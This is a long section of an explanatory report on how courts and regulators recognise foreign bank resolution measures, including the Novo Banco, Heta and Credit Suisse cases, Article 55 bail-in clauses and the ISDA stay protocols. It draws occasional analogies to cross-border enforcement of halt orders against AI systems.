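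On Sunday 3 August, the Bank of Portugal, which is also the country's resolution authority, created a bridge bank called Novo Banco and moved BES's healthy assets and most of its liabilities there. Novo Banco received €4.9 billion of rescue funds. Troubled assets and certain debts stayed with BES, which became the "bad bank". Portuguese law did not allow the transfer of any debt owed to an entity that held more than 2 percent of BES's shares, and the Bank of Portugal's decision repeated this exclusion. The decision did not name the Oak loan, but the attached balance sheet included it in the total of transferred liabilities.

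According to the opening paragraphs of the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Goldman Sachs International v Novo Banco SA* (2018), the central bank's board received an internal memorandum on 22 December, a week before the first repayment of about $53 million was due. It contained new findings suggesting that Oak had lent on behalf of Goldman Sachs and that Goldman held more than 2 percent of BES. The board decided the same day that the loan "was not transferred to Novo Banco", with effect from 3 August. Goldman replied that it had only arranged the loan and did not own that many shares. In February 2015 the board upheld its decision but accepted that a court would ultimately have to settle whether the loan was eligible for transfer.

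Goldman and funds that had taken part in the loan, including New Zealand's public pension fund, sued Novo Banco in London. They wanted repayment from the solvent bridge bank rather than from the failed BES. The English courts had jurisdiction over Novo Banco only if it had become a party to the loan agreement, so the preliminary argument over jurisdiction was also likely to decide who owed the money.

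Novo Banco lost at first, in the High Court in August 2015. *Bank Resolution* (2015), a client memo from the law firm Shearman & Sterling, explains the judge's reasoning. He treated the case as an ordinary claim on a debt. He accepted that Article 66 of the BRRD obliged him to give effect to transfers, including a transfer back from the bridge bank to the original bank. But the December decision declared that the loan had never moved, rather than transferring it back, and the judge found no power to make such a declaration in the directive's list. He therefore thought he could disregard the decision.

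The Court of Appeal reversed this in 2016. According to Pinsent Masons, the law firm that acted for Novo Banco, the court considered the choice of English law irrelevant because the Portuguese measures meant that the agreement did not bind Novo Banco. In July 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the outcome. Its press summary shows that the judges relied mainly on Article 3 of the 2001 directive, which requires a home state's measure to take effect elsewhere in accordance with the home state's laws and procedures.

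Lord Sumption, who wrote the judgment, reasoned that the August decision was plainly a measure that England had to recognise, and that English courts had to apply it as Portuguese law would. Both sides accepted that under Portuguese law the December decision was conclusive unless a Portuguese court set it aside. An English court therefore had to treat the loan as never having left BES. It made no difference whether the December decision would have qualified for recognition on its own, because it determined what the August decision had done. He also rejected the argument that the December decision was only provisional while Goldman challenged it in Portugal, because under the BRRD an appeal does not automatically suspend the decision.

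Under the High Court's approach, Novo Banco would have owed the debt in London and BES would have owed it in Lisbon. An authority dividing up a bank over a weekend also needs room to correct mistakes, and the Supreme Court's reasoning extends recognition to the corrections. But a lender who had chosen English law and English courts found that a foreign authority could, four months later, retroactively change which bank owed the debt, and that an English judge could not examine whether the authority had been right to do so. This objection is serious only if the authority's own courts are slow or biased.

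The December decision had immediate legal effect in England, but it took three and a half years and three levels of court to establish this. A delay that long might be tolerable for a debt, because a court can later order payment with interest. It would defeat an AI halt order if the provider could keep the system running in the meantime. The officials who issued the order would probably also need to amend it, for instance if they found more copies of the model, and their foreign partners would have to recognise the amendments too.

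### Going to the home courts

Morrison & Foerster's *English Law Routes Exhausted for Banco Esporito Santo Creditors* advised that, after the Supreme Court's ruling, aggrieved creditors had to challenge a resolution in the courts of the country that ordered it, where time limits can be extremely short. Goldman's challenge in Portugal was still undecided in July 2018. In December 2015, the Bank of Portugal had also decided that the Oak loan should stay with BES because it resembled a bond, even if a final judgment went against the central bank's earlier decisions. A lender who won on the 2 percent rule would still have had to overcome this decision.

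A larger dispute shows how long the home courts can take. On 29 December 2015 the Bank of Portugal moved five series of senior bonds, worth €2.2 billion, from Novo Banco back to BES, where they lost nearly all their value. Investment firms including Pimco and BlackRock sued, arguing that the transfer was discriminatory because it affected only foreign investors. Some funds also boycotted new Portuguese government debt, according to *Grandes fundos do BES contra Banco de Portugal*, an explainer from the Portuguese business newspaper ECO.

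A Lisbon court rejected the claims in a test case covering 38 lawsuits. According to ECO (2026), the judges found that the central bank had used an objective criterion by imposing losses only on investors with bonds above €100,000, to protect small savers. They also held that the law requires equitable, but not necessarily equal, treatment of different classes of creditor. Portugal's Supreme Administrative Court dismissed an appeal in May 2026 and refused on 9 September to annul that ruling, more than ten years after the transfer (ECO, *Supremo volta a dar nega a grandes fundos do BES em disputa*, 2026). Other investors, suing through three Mauritian companies, took Portugal to arbitration at the World Bank and claimed about €260 million. Sábado's *Resolução do BES* reported that they lost by two votes to one.

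None of this proves that the Portuguese courts were biased, and the arbitrators, who were independent of Portugal, reached the same result. But investors who must wait a decade for a final decision have reason to demand more protection before they accept another state's measures. Under a similar rule for AI halt orders, a German company that lost access to an American model would have to bring its complaint to an American court.

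The automatic recognition that Lord Sumption applied depended on a shared body of law, and it ended in Britain when that law stopped applying there at the end of 2020. A Portuguese measure now needs a recognition instrument from the Bank of England, with Treasury approval, like a measure from any other foreign country.

### Germany and the Heta moratorium

A German court had meanwhile refused to give effect to an Austrian measure under the same directives. The measure concerned Heta Asset Resolution, which had taken over much of the failed Austrian bank Hypo Alpe Adria in order to wind it down. Heta was wholly owned by the Austrian state and managed about €18 billion in assets, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2015). On 1 March 2015 the Austrian Financial Market Authority (FMA), acting as resolution authority, postponed payment of most of Heta's debts, including interest, until 31 May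 2016. This moratorium was much more severe than a two-day stay on termination rights, because it stopped payments for fifteen months.

One of the creditors was the German bank BayernLB, a former owner of Hypo Alpe Adria. It sued Heta in Munich, where the regional court had to decide whether Germany was obliged to recognise the moratorium. Recognition was in doubt because the BRRD covers banks and certain investment firms, and Heta no longer had a banking licence. Austria had dealt with this by naming Heta in its law implementing the directive.

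On 8 May 2015 the court held that Austria's action went beyond the scope of the BRRD, so Germany had no duty to recognise it. The court ordered Heta to pay €1.03 billion and 1.29 billion Swiss francs plus interest, about €2.3 billion in all, as Retail Banker International reported. This conflicted with an Austrian order not to pay, and Heta appealed.

Creditors also distrusted Austria's motives. The Austrian state owned the debtor, had extended the resolution law to cover it, and ran the authority that suspended its debts. An earlier Austrian law, from 2014, cancelled the claims of Heta's junior creditors in full, but the Austrian Constitutional Court annulled it in July 2015. Lehmann (2016), in *Bail-in and Private International Law*, called the Heta case a "particularly striking example of abusive and discriminating resolution". The law firm GÖRG, which sued Heta in Frankfurt for a group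 of creditors, described its case as the latest in a series of actions, mostly by German creditors.

Novo Banco and Heta can be reconciled despite their different outcomes. BES was a licensed bank, and nobody doubted that the directives covered its resolution, so the English courts left the correctness of the Portuguese decisions to Portugal. The Munich court found that the directive did not cover Heta, so it did not need to ask whether Austria had treated creditors fairly. A host court can accept the home authority's judgment on everything within the agreed scope and still decide for itself where that scope ends. A home government that extends its own law beyond that scope therefore cannot count on other countries to recognise its actions.

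An agreement to recognise AI halt orders could face the same problem. If it covered models above a certain size, and one country later extended its law to smaller ones, a court elsewhere could reasonably refuse to enforce the extension. EU states can get a binding interpretation of a directive from the Court of Justice, but countries without a common court would have no one to settle such a disagreement.

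Lehmann concluded from the early cases that cooperation between regulators is not enough, because the effect of a resolution ultimately depends on the courts. He proposed a legislative guide or, ideally, a model law on resolution that countries could adopt in similar terms.

Negotiated payments ended the Heta dispute. In 2015 Austria settled with Bavaria, the German state that controlled BayernLB, and paid it €1.23 billion. In October 2016 almost all the remaining creditors accepted an offer from a fund set up by Carinthia, the Austrian province that had guaranteed much of the debt. Senior bondholders received about 90 percent of face value. The guarantee gave Heta's creditors a second debtor to pursue, which most creditors of a failed bank do not have.

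## Contract clauses that recognise a bail-in, and the Credit Suisse rescue

A member state's bail-in does not automatically affect contracts outside the EU, so EU law makes banks get their creditors' consent in advance. Article 55 of the BRRD, the European Union's *Directive 2014/59/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), requires banks to include a term in most contracts under non-EU law in which the other party accepts a possible bail-in.

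### Which contracts need the clause

Article 55 applies to a bank's existing debts and to sums it may come to owe. The bank must add the clause if the law of a non-EU country governs the contract and the bank took on the liability after its member state's rules came into effect. It needs no clause for liabilities that an authority could not bail in, such as insured deposits, or for the deposits of individuals and small businesses, which rank ahead of ordinary debts. The rule covers bonds and large companies' uninsured deposits, and it has covered many promises to indemnify suppliers.

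The clause is also unnecessary where the foreign country's law, or a binding agreement with that country, already allows a member state's authority to cut the debt. Authorities may also exempt banks that they expect to liquidate rather than recapitalise.

An authority can ask a bank for a legal opinion that the clause is enforceable. If the bank has left the clause out, the authority may still bail in the debt under its own law, but a foreign court has no contractual reason to accept the result.

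### How the clause reduces the debt

Consent avoids the territorial limit because it works through the law governing the contract. An English judge will not apply a German resolution statute to an English contract merely because the debtor is German, but will enforce the parties' agreement that the debt will shrink if a resolution authority uses certain powers. The authority's decision then affects what is owed under the contract, much as an interest rate published in Frankfurt can determine what a borrower in London owes. Lehmann notes that the usual conflict between legal systems changes where the parties have expressly consented to each other's resolution. He adds that shares need no consent clause because the law of the failing company's own country already governs them.

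In paraphrase, a creditor who signs a clause that meets Article 55 accepts these terms:

- A resolution authority may have the power to write down or convert this debt.
- If the authority reduces the principal or the outstanding amount, the lower figure binds the creditor.
- If the authority converts the debt, normally into shares in the bank, the creditor must accept the conversion.
- If the authority cancels the debt, the creditor must accept the cancellation.

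The bank's defence in court comes from the creditor's agreement to be bound, because the acknowledgement in the opening line would, on its own, show only that the creditor knew of the risk.

Suppose a German bank has sold an investor an English-law bond for €1,000. The bank fails, and the German authority writes off €500 of the bond and converts €300 into shares:

amount due = €1,000 − €500 − €300 = €200

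If the bond has no clause and the Bank of England has not recognised the German write-down, the investor can sue in London for €1,000, because under the Gibbs rule the write-down is no defence. The claim is worth bringing because other creditors' losses have just recapitalised the bank and it can afford to pay. If the bond has the clause, the contract fixes the debt at €200. The investor's claim for the other €800 then fails without the judge having to decide whether German law applies in England, and the bank does not default by refusing to pay it.

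The judge must still decide whether the authority used a power that the clause describes. If a government extended its resolution law to a company outside the directive, as the Munich court found Austria had done with Heta, a creditor could argue that it had never agreed to that. A clause does not contain the grounds for refusal found in a recognition statute. A creditor who signs it gives up those objections in advance, and the host government has no role.

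### Contracts that banks could not change

A bank that sells a bond writes the terms, and investors who dislike the clause can ask for a higher return or buy something else. The bank has much less control over other contracts, such as letters of credit, in which it promises to pay an exporter who presents the right shipping documents. Banks worldwide issue these letters under shared rules and in standard message formats, so one bank cannot add a bail-in clause without disrupting the system. A foreign clearing house applies one rulebook to all its members. Some counterparties could change their contracts but refused, because the clause offered them nothing and a bank from outside the EU would not ask for it.

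The United Kingdom, then still a member state, ran into the problem early. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, applied the rule to bonds and capital instruments from 19 February 2015. It gave banks until 1 January 2016 for all other liabilities, including trade finance, operational liabilities and debts to clearing houses and similar bodies outside the EU. On 25 November 2015, five weeks before that deadline, the PRA offered to waive the rule where compliance was impracticable, but only for these other liabilities.

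The directive itself contained no such exception. In 2016 a national authority asked the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts detailed banking rules, whether a bank had to comply even when doing so was impracticable, as the EBA's *Contractual recognition of bail-in* records. The European Commission then proposed an amendment, and member states argued over its wording. *Article 55 BRRD* (2017), a Council of the EU working paper for their negotiators, noted that "impracticable" was ambiguous. Member states had also not settled who should decide, or whether resolution authorities should grant waivers case by case.

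Under the 2019 amendment, the bank first decides whether it can add the clause. If it concludes that doing so is "legally or otherwise impracticable", it notifies the resolution authority and gives its reasons, and its duty to add the clause lapses when the authority receives the notice. If the authority disagrees, it can order the bank to add the clause. A&O Shearman's *Revisions to EU Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive Finalized* (2019) explains that a bank can never use the exception for unsecured bonds or for Additional Tier 1 and Tier 2 capital instruments. An authority would cut these debts first, so the EU relaxed the rule only for debts that matter less in a bail-in.

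If an EU bank uses the exception, the liability without the clause does not count towards the minimum amount of capital and debt the bank must have available to absorb losses. Bail-in also becomes harder if too many contracts lack the clause. Suppose an authority needs €400 million from a class of debts worth €1 billion. Shared equally, the loss is 40 cents per euro. If €250 million of the class has no clause and the authority leaves it alone, the holders of the other €750 million bear the whole loss, about 53 cents per euro. If they would have lost only 50 cents per euro in a liquidation, they could together claim €25 million in compensation. An authority must therefore assess the effect as soon as it finds that debts without the clause, together with those excluded from bail-in for other reasons, exceed 10 percent of a class. It can then order the bank to remove any serious obstacle to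 resolution.

The detailed rules took two more years. The EBA's *Consultation paper on impracticability of contractual recognition* (2020) set out draft conditions for the exception, and a counterparty's refusal to sign was not among them. A bank whose counterparty refused therefore had to break the rule or give up the business. *Response to eBA consults on technical standards on impracticability of contractual recognition*, a submission to the consultation, raised the concern that EU banks would be at a disadvantage, citing British guidance under which a bank may omit the clause if it would owe money only after breaching the contract. The EBA (2020) published its final draft that December, and the Commission adopted rules on the subject in May 2021.

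EU legislators have since narrowed the requirement again, through an amending directive in force since 10 May 2026. According to the law firm Clifford Chance, they considered the existing rule and its notification procedure unnecessarily broad and complex. From 12 May 2028, banks that would go into ordinary insolvency, and subsidiaries that are not due for resolution, will generally no longer need the clause. Other banks will be able to use the exception without giving notice each time, unless the debts without a clause exceed 10 percent of a class. Liabilities that depend entirely on an uncertain future event, such as an indemnity against possible claims by third parties, will also be exempt. Clifford Chance expects this last change to have only a limited effect, because liabilities that arise from past events will still need the clause.

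Compute providers would have one advantage over these banks, since they usually write their own standard terms. But a bail-in can succeed even if some contracts lack the clause, because other creditors can absorb the shortfall, whereas one provider without a halt-recognition clause might be enough to keep a copy of an AI system running.

### The resolution that Switzerland prepared

Customers pulled their money out of Credit Suisse, a Swiss G-SIB, in two waves. In the first half of October 2022, after rating downgrades and rumours on social media, they withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs (CHF) a day. The bank had CHF 230 billion of assets it could quickly turn into cash, and it survived without help from the central bank. A second run began on 15 March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States. Credit Suisse asked the Swiss National Bank for emergency loans that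 day, and in the evening the national bank said it was ready to lend if necessary. By Sunday 19 March the Swiss regulator, the Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), considered Credit Suisse no longer viable because it was running out of cash, although it still met its capital requirements.

According to the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), FINMA had a resolution ready that weekend. It would have used its powers only on the group's top company, a strategy called single point of entry. Foreign subsidiaries would have stayed open, and foreign authorities would mainly have had to accept what happened to the parent's debts. The plan would have wiped out the shareholders and the Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which absorb losses before other debt, and turned more than CHF 50 billion of debt into capital. On Monday the bank would have reopened under new managers, with a central bank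 facility of CHF 100 billion. Its common equity would have been about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets (loans and investments, with riskier ones counted more heavily), far above what regulators require.

Much of the preparation concerned recognition abroad. English law governed some of the bonds that FINMA planned to convert, so its decision had to work in countries where Swiss law has no force. FINMA had involved the bank's crisis management group since the summer of 2022 and discussed two valuations with it. While its lawyers were still working on the German text of the draft resolution order, FINMA gave foreign officials English translations so that they could prepare their own recognition decisions. Members of the group received near-final documents on the Saturday morning. The preparations had cut the time FINMA needed to carry out a resolution from between seven and ten days to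 five days. Foreign authorities told the FSB that they had been ready to support the plan and confident that it could work.

The Swiss authorities nevertheless arranged a merger. On 19 March, UBS, the country's other G-SIB, agreed to buy Credit Suisse for CHF 3 billion in UBS shares. The government guaranteed up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion. It also passed an emergency decree that removed the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the deal. UBS gave up the guarantee in August 2023, and the government never had to pay under it.

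The authorities feared that a bail-in, so soon after several American banks had failed, could set off further trouble in Switzerland and elsewhere. They also doubted that it would restore customers' trust, whereas the merger gave customers an immediate answer about the bank's future. Their doubt was reasonable, because Credit Suisse did not fail for lack of capital, and a bail-in creates capital rather than cash. The fear of wider panic is more open to dispute. A Swiss government expert group on banking stability found that the national bank and the finance ministry stressed the risk of a global crisis, but that most of the people it interviewed thought the danger much less serious. The 13 large investors the FSB interviewed had mostly expected a bail-in, and saw the collapse as specific to Credit Suisse.

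The Swiss could in principle have combined the two approaches by selling the bank to UBS within a resolution, wiping out shareholders before bondholders lost anything. FINMA had not planned for this because it thought the bank too large and complex to transfer whole. According to the Swiss authorities, such a sale would also have needed an emergency decree to override UBS's shareholders.

The FSB concluded that the case confirmed its resolution framework, because the Swiss had a workable alternative to the merger. But the FSB was judging its own standard, in consultation with the authorities involved in the rescue, and no one can know how the markets would have reacted to that alternative on the Monday. Its evidence on recognition is stronger, because it describes documents and commitments that existed by that weekend. Nothing in its review suggests that the Swiss chose the merger because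 of a foreign authority's refusal. However, the alternative plan took months of intensive work on one bank whose difficulties were already public, and a government that discovers a dangerous AI system may not have that long.

### An obstacle that consent does not remove

The review did identify a legal problem in the United States. US securities law treats converting a bond into shares as a sale of the shares. The issuer must either register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which means publishing a prospectus and audited accounts, or qualify for an exemption. This applies to any bond held by US investors, whichever law governs the bond. US investors held a significant portion of the Credit Suisse bonds that FINMA planned to convert.

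The SEC told the FSB that the exemption most likely to fit a European bail-in has three conditions. The same company must have issued the old bonds and the new shares, the shares must go only to the existing bondholders, and nobody may receive a commission for soliciting the bondholders. The SEC does not confirm in advance that a company qualifies, so Credit Suisse had to rely on its American lawyers, and FINMA designed a conversion that it expected to comply. Even an exempt bank must avoid misleading investors, so it needs up-to-date accounts that show the effect of the bail-in. The SEC's staff thought these would be difficult to compile over a resolution weekend without earlier preparation.

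A bail-in clause does little to solve this problem, because a bondholder can agree to accept shares but cannot excuse the bank from a public rule that a regulator enforces. A halt-recognition clause would have the same limit if the law where the data centre is located required the provider to keep a service running, for example for a hospital.

Lawyers disagreed about how serious the obstacle was. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb thought exemptions would probably be available and that the SEC's staff had not cast doubt on them. bankregblog, in *Are the U.S. Securities Laws Really an Impediment to a Bank Bail-In?*, reported that Rodge Cohen, a veteran banking lawyer, told an advisory committee of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US resolution authority, in late 2023 that nearly all securities lawyers believed a bail-in was not a new sale. If the SEC disagreed, he said, it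 could solve the problem by granting an exemption or publishing a letter promising not to take action, with a standard form of disclosure attached.

Richard Herring of the Wharton School was less reassured. He argued that the bonds would be less useful than everyone had assumed if authorities had to negotiate with securities regulators each time. Sebastiano Laviola, a member of the EU's Single Resolution Board who had led the drafting of the FSB's review, replied that a lawsuit by dissatisfied investors would not undo the bail-in, though uncertainty could damage its credibility. The blog's author was not sure this was true in America, where the SEC itself might ask a court to stop the conversion. Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, suggested that if the bonds did not work, they should stop counting towards banks' loss-absorbing requirements, which would give banks a reason to settle the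 matter with the SEC.

The problem came to wide attention only after a decade of planning, though nobody at the meeting called it insoluble. Laviola said he was not sure that everybody across the world had been aware of it. The SEC joined Credit Suisse's crisis management group only after FINMA invited it in November 2022, and this took some time because the commissioners had to approve the group's cooperation agreement. The FSB included cross-border bail-in in its 2024 work programme.

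### The write-off of the AT1 bonds

The best-known litigation over Credit Suisse concerns the bank's AT1 bonds, not the bail-in that FINMA prepared. FINMA ordered the bank to write off the bonds on 19 March 2023 as part of the merger. They had a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion, but their market value two days earlier was only about CHF 5 billion.

AT1 bonds count towards a bank's capital because their terms provide for losses while the bank is still operating. The Credit Suisse bonds allowed the bank to cancel the debt entirely after a "viability event" defined in the contract. FINMA did not put the bank into resolution, so the usual order of losses did not apply. Shareholders, who would normally lose everything before any bondholder, received CHF 3 billion, while the AT1 holders received nothing. The Bank of England, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the Single Resolution Board made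 statements to reassure investors in other banks' AT1 bonds.

About 3,000 bondholders brought some 360 cases in Switzerland, arguing that neither the contract nor any law allowed the write-off. FINMA and UBS replied that the contractual conditions had been met, and that the Banking Act, the Financial Market Supervision Act and an emergency ordinance also provided a legal basis. The government had added the relevant article of the ordinance on the day of the write-off. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), FINMA also argued that its order was a political act of state security, which no court could review.

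On 1 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the bondholders in a lead case and revoked FINMA's order. According to the court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025), Credit Suisse had enough capital on 19 March, so no viability event had occurred. The court also held that, on a reasonable reading of the prospectus, the liquidity provided by the government and the central bank did not affect the bank's capital. The FSB had taken the opposite view in its review two years earlier, stating that the public support triggered the write-off under the bonds' terms.

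The contract did not justify the write-off, so the court considered whether a statute did. Cancelling the bonds seriously interfered with property rights and therefore required a clear legal basis. The judges found the banking statute too vague and concerned with other matters. They held the emergency article unconstitutional for several reasons, including that it violated the guarantee of ownership.

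The bonds remain worthless for now despite the ruling. The court left open whether the write-off should be reversed, and FINMA (2025) announced an appeal within days. UBS also appealed. The court then suspended the other cases until the Federal Supreme Court rules (Federal Administrative Court, *Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* reports that the Supreme Court has put the lower court's decision on hold.

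The appeal was still pending in early October 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*. The article covers a separate dispute, in which the Supreme Court upheld the finance ministry's order to cut bonuses at Credit Suisse after the rescue because it thought the lower court had read the existing banking law too narrowly. The ruling suggests some sympathy for the authorities' use of their powers in the rescue, but it was based on the public interest in not paying bonuses out of state aid and did not involve a contract with a defined trigger.

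If the Supreme Court upholds the ruling, creditors who agreed to a write-off in one defined event will not have agreed to one that the authorities thought necessary for other reasons. An Article 55 clause is less open to this argument because the creditor agrees to be bound by the use of a public power, not merely by the outcome of a contractual test. But the power still has to exist. A foreign court that follows the home country's law, as the UK Supreme Court did in the Novo Banco case, would presumably also have to follow a home court that annulled the measure.

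### Claims outside Switzerland

A group of international bondholders also sued Switzerland in New York in June 2024, seeking about $370 million. The district court dismissed the claim in the autumn of 2025, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2026. According to Bluewin's *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland*, the judges reasoned that Switzerland had acted as a regulator, not a market participant. It was therefore entitled to sovereign immunity, which generally protects a state from lawsuits in another country's courts.

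Foreign investors can also bring claims under investment treaties, in which states agree in advance to arbitration. DLA Piper counted at least five notices of dispute against Switzerland by November 2025. *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* (Khosa, 2026) reports that Japanese bondholders have begun proceedings at the World Bank's arbitration centre under the trade agreement between Japan and Switzerland, alleging unlawful expropriation and unfair treatment. Khosa argues that the Swiss ruling strengthens such claims, though it does not bind the arbitrators. Khosa's firm, Withers, has an interest in that conclusion because it is assembling a group of bondholders for a treaty claim, with money from a litigation funder. The investors who brought a similar claim against Portugal over the BES resolution lost.

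Sovereign immunity protects the government that gives an order but not a private company that carries it out. A customer that lost its processors because of a foreign halt order would find it hard to sue the foreign government in its home courts, so it would have good reason to sue the compute provider.

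## The ISDA protocols that made resolution stays binding abroad

Article 55 left each bank to add a bail-in clause to its own contracts. Regulators had a quicker way to introduce the stay on early termination rights described in Key Attribute 4.3, because most privately traded derivatives already use the ISDA Master Agreement. In 2015, ISDA had more than 850 member institutions from 68 countries, including banks, fund managers, insurers and energy companies. It cannot impose terms on them, but it can change thousands of contracts at once through a protocol, a standard text that amends all covered contracts between any two firms that have both signed up to it. ISDA later published protocols for the bail-in clause too, in 2016 and 2017, for banks from twelve countries.

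### The letter of November 2013

In November 2013 the FDIC announced that it had written jointly to ISDA with the Bank of England, FINMA and the German regulator BaFin. ISDA's own accounts list Japan as a fifth authority. BaFin's *Joint initiative on derivatives* (2013) describes the letter as a call to revise the master agreements used for derivatives worldwide. Business Standard reported that the authorities wanted a "short-term" delay before counterparties could close out their contracts. ISDA (2013) replied on 6 November that it had been discussing the problem with policymakers and traders all year and would concentrate on drafting a standard provision.

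A working group of banks and fund managers then wrote the ISDA 2014 Resolution Stay Protocol, in consultation with the regulators. Eighteen of the world's largest derivatives dealers, including JP Morgan Chase, Deutsche Bank, UBS and Credit Suisse, signed it in November 2014, and it took effect between them on 1 January 2015. Lawyers at ISDA and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb reported in *A Step Closer to Ending Too-Big-To-Fail* (Geen, Grosshandler and colleagues, 2015) that stays then covered more than 90 percent of these banks' outstanding derivatives by face value. That figure overstates the protocol's effect because it includes trades with any counterparty under a governing law that already imposed the stay. The protocol added only trades among the 18 banks.

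To sign, a firm submits a standard letter through ISDA's website and pays a fee, which was $1,000 for the 2015 version. It cannot change the wording or choose which of the other signatories to accept. Without a protocol, eighteen banks would have had to negotiate 153 separate amendments, one for each pair. A firm can later withhold the terms from new signatories by giving notice in October, but the amendments it has already made stay in force unless the other party agrees to change them.

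On 12 November 2015, ISDA (2015) announced a replacement, the ISDA 2015 Universal Resolution Stay Protocol, with 21 banking groups as initial signatories. It also covers securities financing, which includes securities loans and repurchase agreements (repos). In a repo, a firm sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back later at a slightly higher price, which is in effect a loan secured on the bond. By September 2017, 26 G-SIBs had signed.

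### Accepting another country's stay

In Section 1 of the protocol, each signatory agrees to limit its termination rights if its counterparty, or the counterparty's parent or guarantor, enters resolution. The signatory then has only the termination rights it would have had if the law of the resolution authority's country governed the contract.

Suppose an American bank has a New York-law swap with the American subsidiary of a British bank, and the British parent enters resolution. A New York judge might not recognise a stay under the UK's Banking Act, and the American bank could then use its cross-default right to terminate. If both sides have signed the protocol, the American bank has agreed to the same limits that would bind it under an English-law contract. The judge can enforce that agreement as a contract term, as with a bail-in clause.

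Similarly, a term that forbids transfer of the contract cannot stop the authority from moving it to a bridge bank if the authority's own law overrides such terms. Some parties choose to have their contracts end automatically on a default, without notice. Section 1 treats automatic termination like a decision to terminate, so the stay applies to it too.

The signatories approved the resolution regimes of six countries in advance: France, Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. A regime from another FSB member, or from the home country of a G-SIB, qualifies only if it meets certain conditions:

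- A temporary stay on termination lasts no more than two business days.
- Certain payments and deliveries continue during the stay.
- The authority protects netting, so it cannot keep the trades that favour the bank and abandon the rest.
- Creditors receive the same treatment whatever their nationality or location.
- The bank, or whoever takes over its contracts, owes as much as the bank owed before.

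Geen and colleagues explain that the protocol's conditions for recognition apply both to a country's law and to what its authority does in an actual resolution, so a country with an acceptable statute could still lose recognition by misusing it. Unlike an Article 55 bail-in clause, the protocol therefore gives counterparties a contractual right to refuse recognition on a few of the grounds available to a host authority.

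### A stay that US bankruptcy law lacks

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis, requires the largest banking groups to plan for failure under ordinary insolvency law, chiefly the Bankruptcy Code. The Code's safe harbours let swap counterparties close out their contracts immediately, and it has no stay on cross-defaults that counterparties could agree to recognise. Section 2 of the protocol therefore creates one by contract. This stay supports the strategy that FINMA later prepared for Credit Suisse, in which only the top company fails and its subsidiaries keep trading.

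Its effect depends on whether the bankrupt company guaranteed the contract. If an affiliate that gave no guarantee files for bankruptcy, the counterparty simply loses the right to terminate for that reason. If the guarantor files under Chapter 11, the counterparty must wait for 48 hours or one business day, whichever is longer. After that it loses the right for good only if the guarantee keeps its value. The bankrupt parent can ensure this in two ways:

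- It can transfer the guarantee, together with its ownership of the subsidiary, to a new bridge company or another buyer that takes on the obligation and keeps paying its creditors.
- It can remain the guarantor if the bankruptcy court ranks payments under the guarantee ahead of its other debts.

In both cases the subsidiary must also keep its licence to do business. A counterparty can still terminate at once if the subsidiary itself becomes insolvent, misses a payment or fails to deliver collateral.

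The drafters also tried to prevent counterparties from using other clauses to get around the stay. Many contracts let a firm terminate if the other side's credit rating falls below a certain level. Under Section 2, a counterparty cannot use such a clause if the subsidiary's rating fell because its parent went bankrupt. A firm that terminates for another reason must be able to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the reason is unrelated to the parent's bankruptcy.

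Section 2 would have changed the start of the Lehman bankruptcy but perhaps not the result. LBSF's counterparties would have had to wait from Monday, when the parent filed, until Wednesday. They would probably have regained their rights then, because the parent had no plan for its guarantees. LBSF's own filing in October would have released any still waiting.

### A parent company that files on a Friday

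Suppose a New York parent company guarantees a swap between its London subsidiary and a Japanese bank. All three have signed the protocol. The parent files under Chapter 11 at 8 p.m. on a Friday in summer, which is 9 a.m. on Saturday in Tokyo.

| New York time | What happens | Can the Japanese bank terminate because of the parent's filing? |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 8 p.m. | The parent files and the stay begins. In Tokyo it is 9 a.m. on Saturday. | No |
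| Saturday and Sunday | The parent asks the court to approve the transfer of its guarantee and its shares in the London subsidiary to a bridge company. | No |
| Sunday, 8 p.m. | The 48 hours end. In Tokyo it is 9 a.m. on Monday. | No, because a business day has not yet passed |
| Monday, during the day | The London subsidiary and the Japanese bank keep making payments and delivering collateral. | No |
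| End of Monday | The stay ends. | Only if the parent has not met the conditions for a permanent override |

The rule that the longer period applies matters here because a stay of 48 hours alone would have ended at the start of the working week in Tokyo, before New York opened. If the parent had filed at 8 p.m. on a Tuesday, the 48 hours would have been the longer period, and the stay would have lasted until 8 p.m. on Thursday.

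If the London subsidiary misses a collateral payment on Monday morning, the Japanese bank can terminate immediately, regardless of the parent's court proceedings. Before it files, the parent therefore needs to give its subsidiaries enough cash to keep paying their bills, because a stay does not provide any.

The US government might instead put the parent into resolution under the Dodd-Frank Act's Orderly Liquidation Authority, with the FDIC in charge. The stay would then last until the end of the next business day, also Monday, and would bind both the parent's counterparties and its subsidiaries'. According to ISDA (2019), the parent's counterparties may suspend payments during the stay, but the subsidiaries' counterparties must keep paying. For a parent in one of the other five approved countries, the stay could last up to two business days, until the end of Tuesday. If the resolution succeeds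 in that time, the stay can become permanent.

### Opting out and the dispute over EU moratoria

Banks that signed early were accepting limits that most of the market had not, so the drafters of the 2015 protocol included two ways out of Section 1. The first applied if a bank's home country was among the six and had no rule by 1 January 2018 that made the bank's counterparties accept its stays. Other signatories could then stop recognising a stay in that bank's resolution. The second applies if a country later changes its resolution law in a way that materially harms termination rights, for example by lengthening the stay. Each signatory decides for itself, in good faith, whether that has happened.

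In November 2016 the European Commission proposed new powers to suspend payments. An authority could have frozen a bank's payments and deliveries for up to five working days before resolution and for another five during it. The existing two-day stay could have followed. ISDA's *Proposed Moratoria Under the BRRD* (2017) calculated the combined effect:

5 days + 5 days + 2 days = 12 consecutive days

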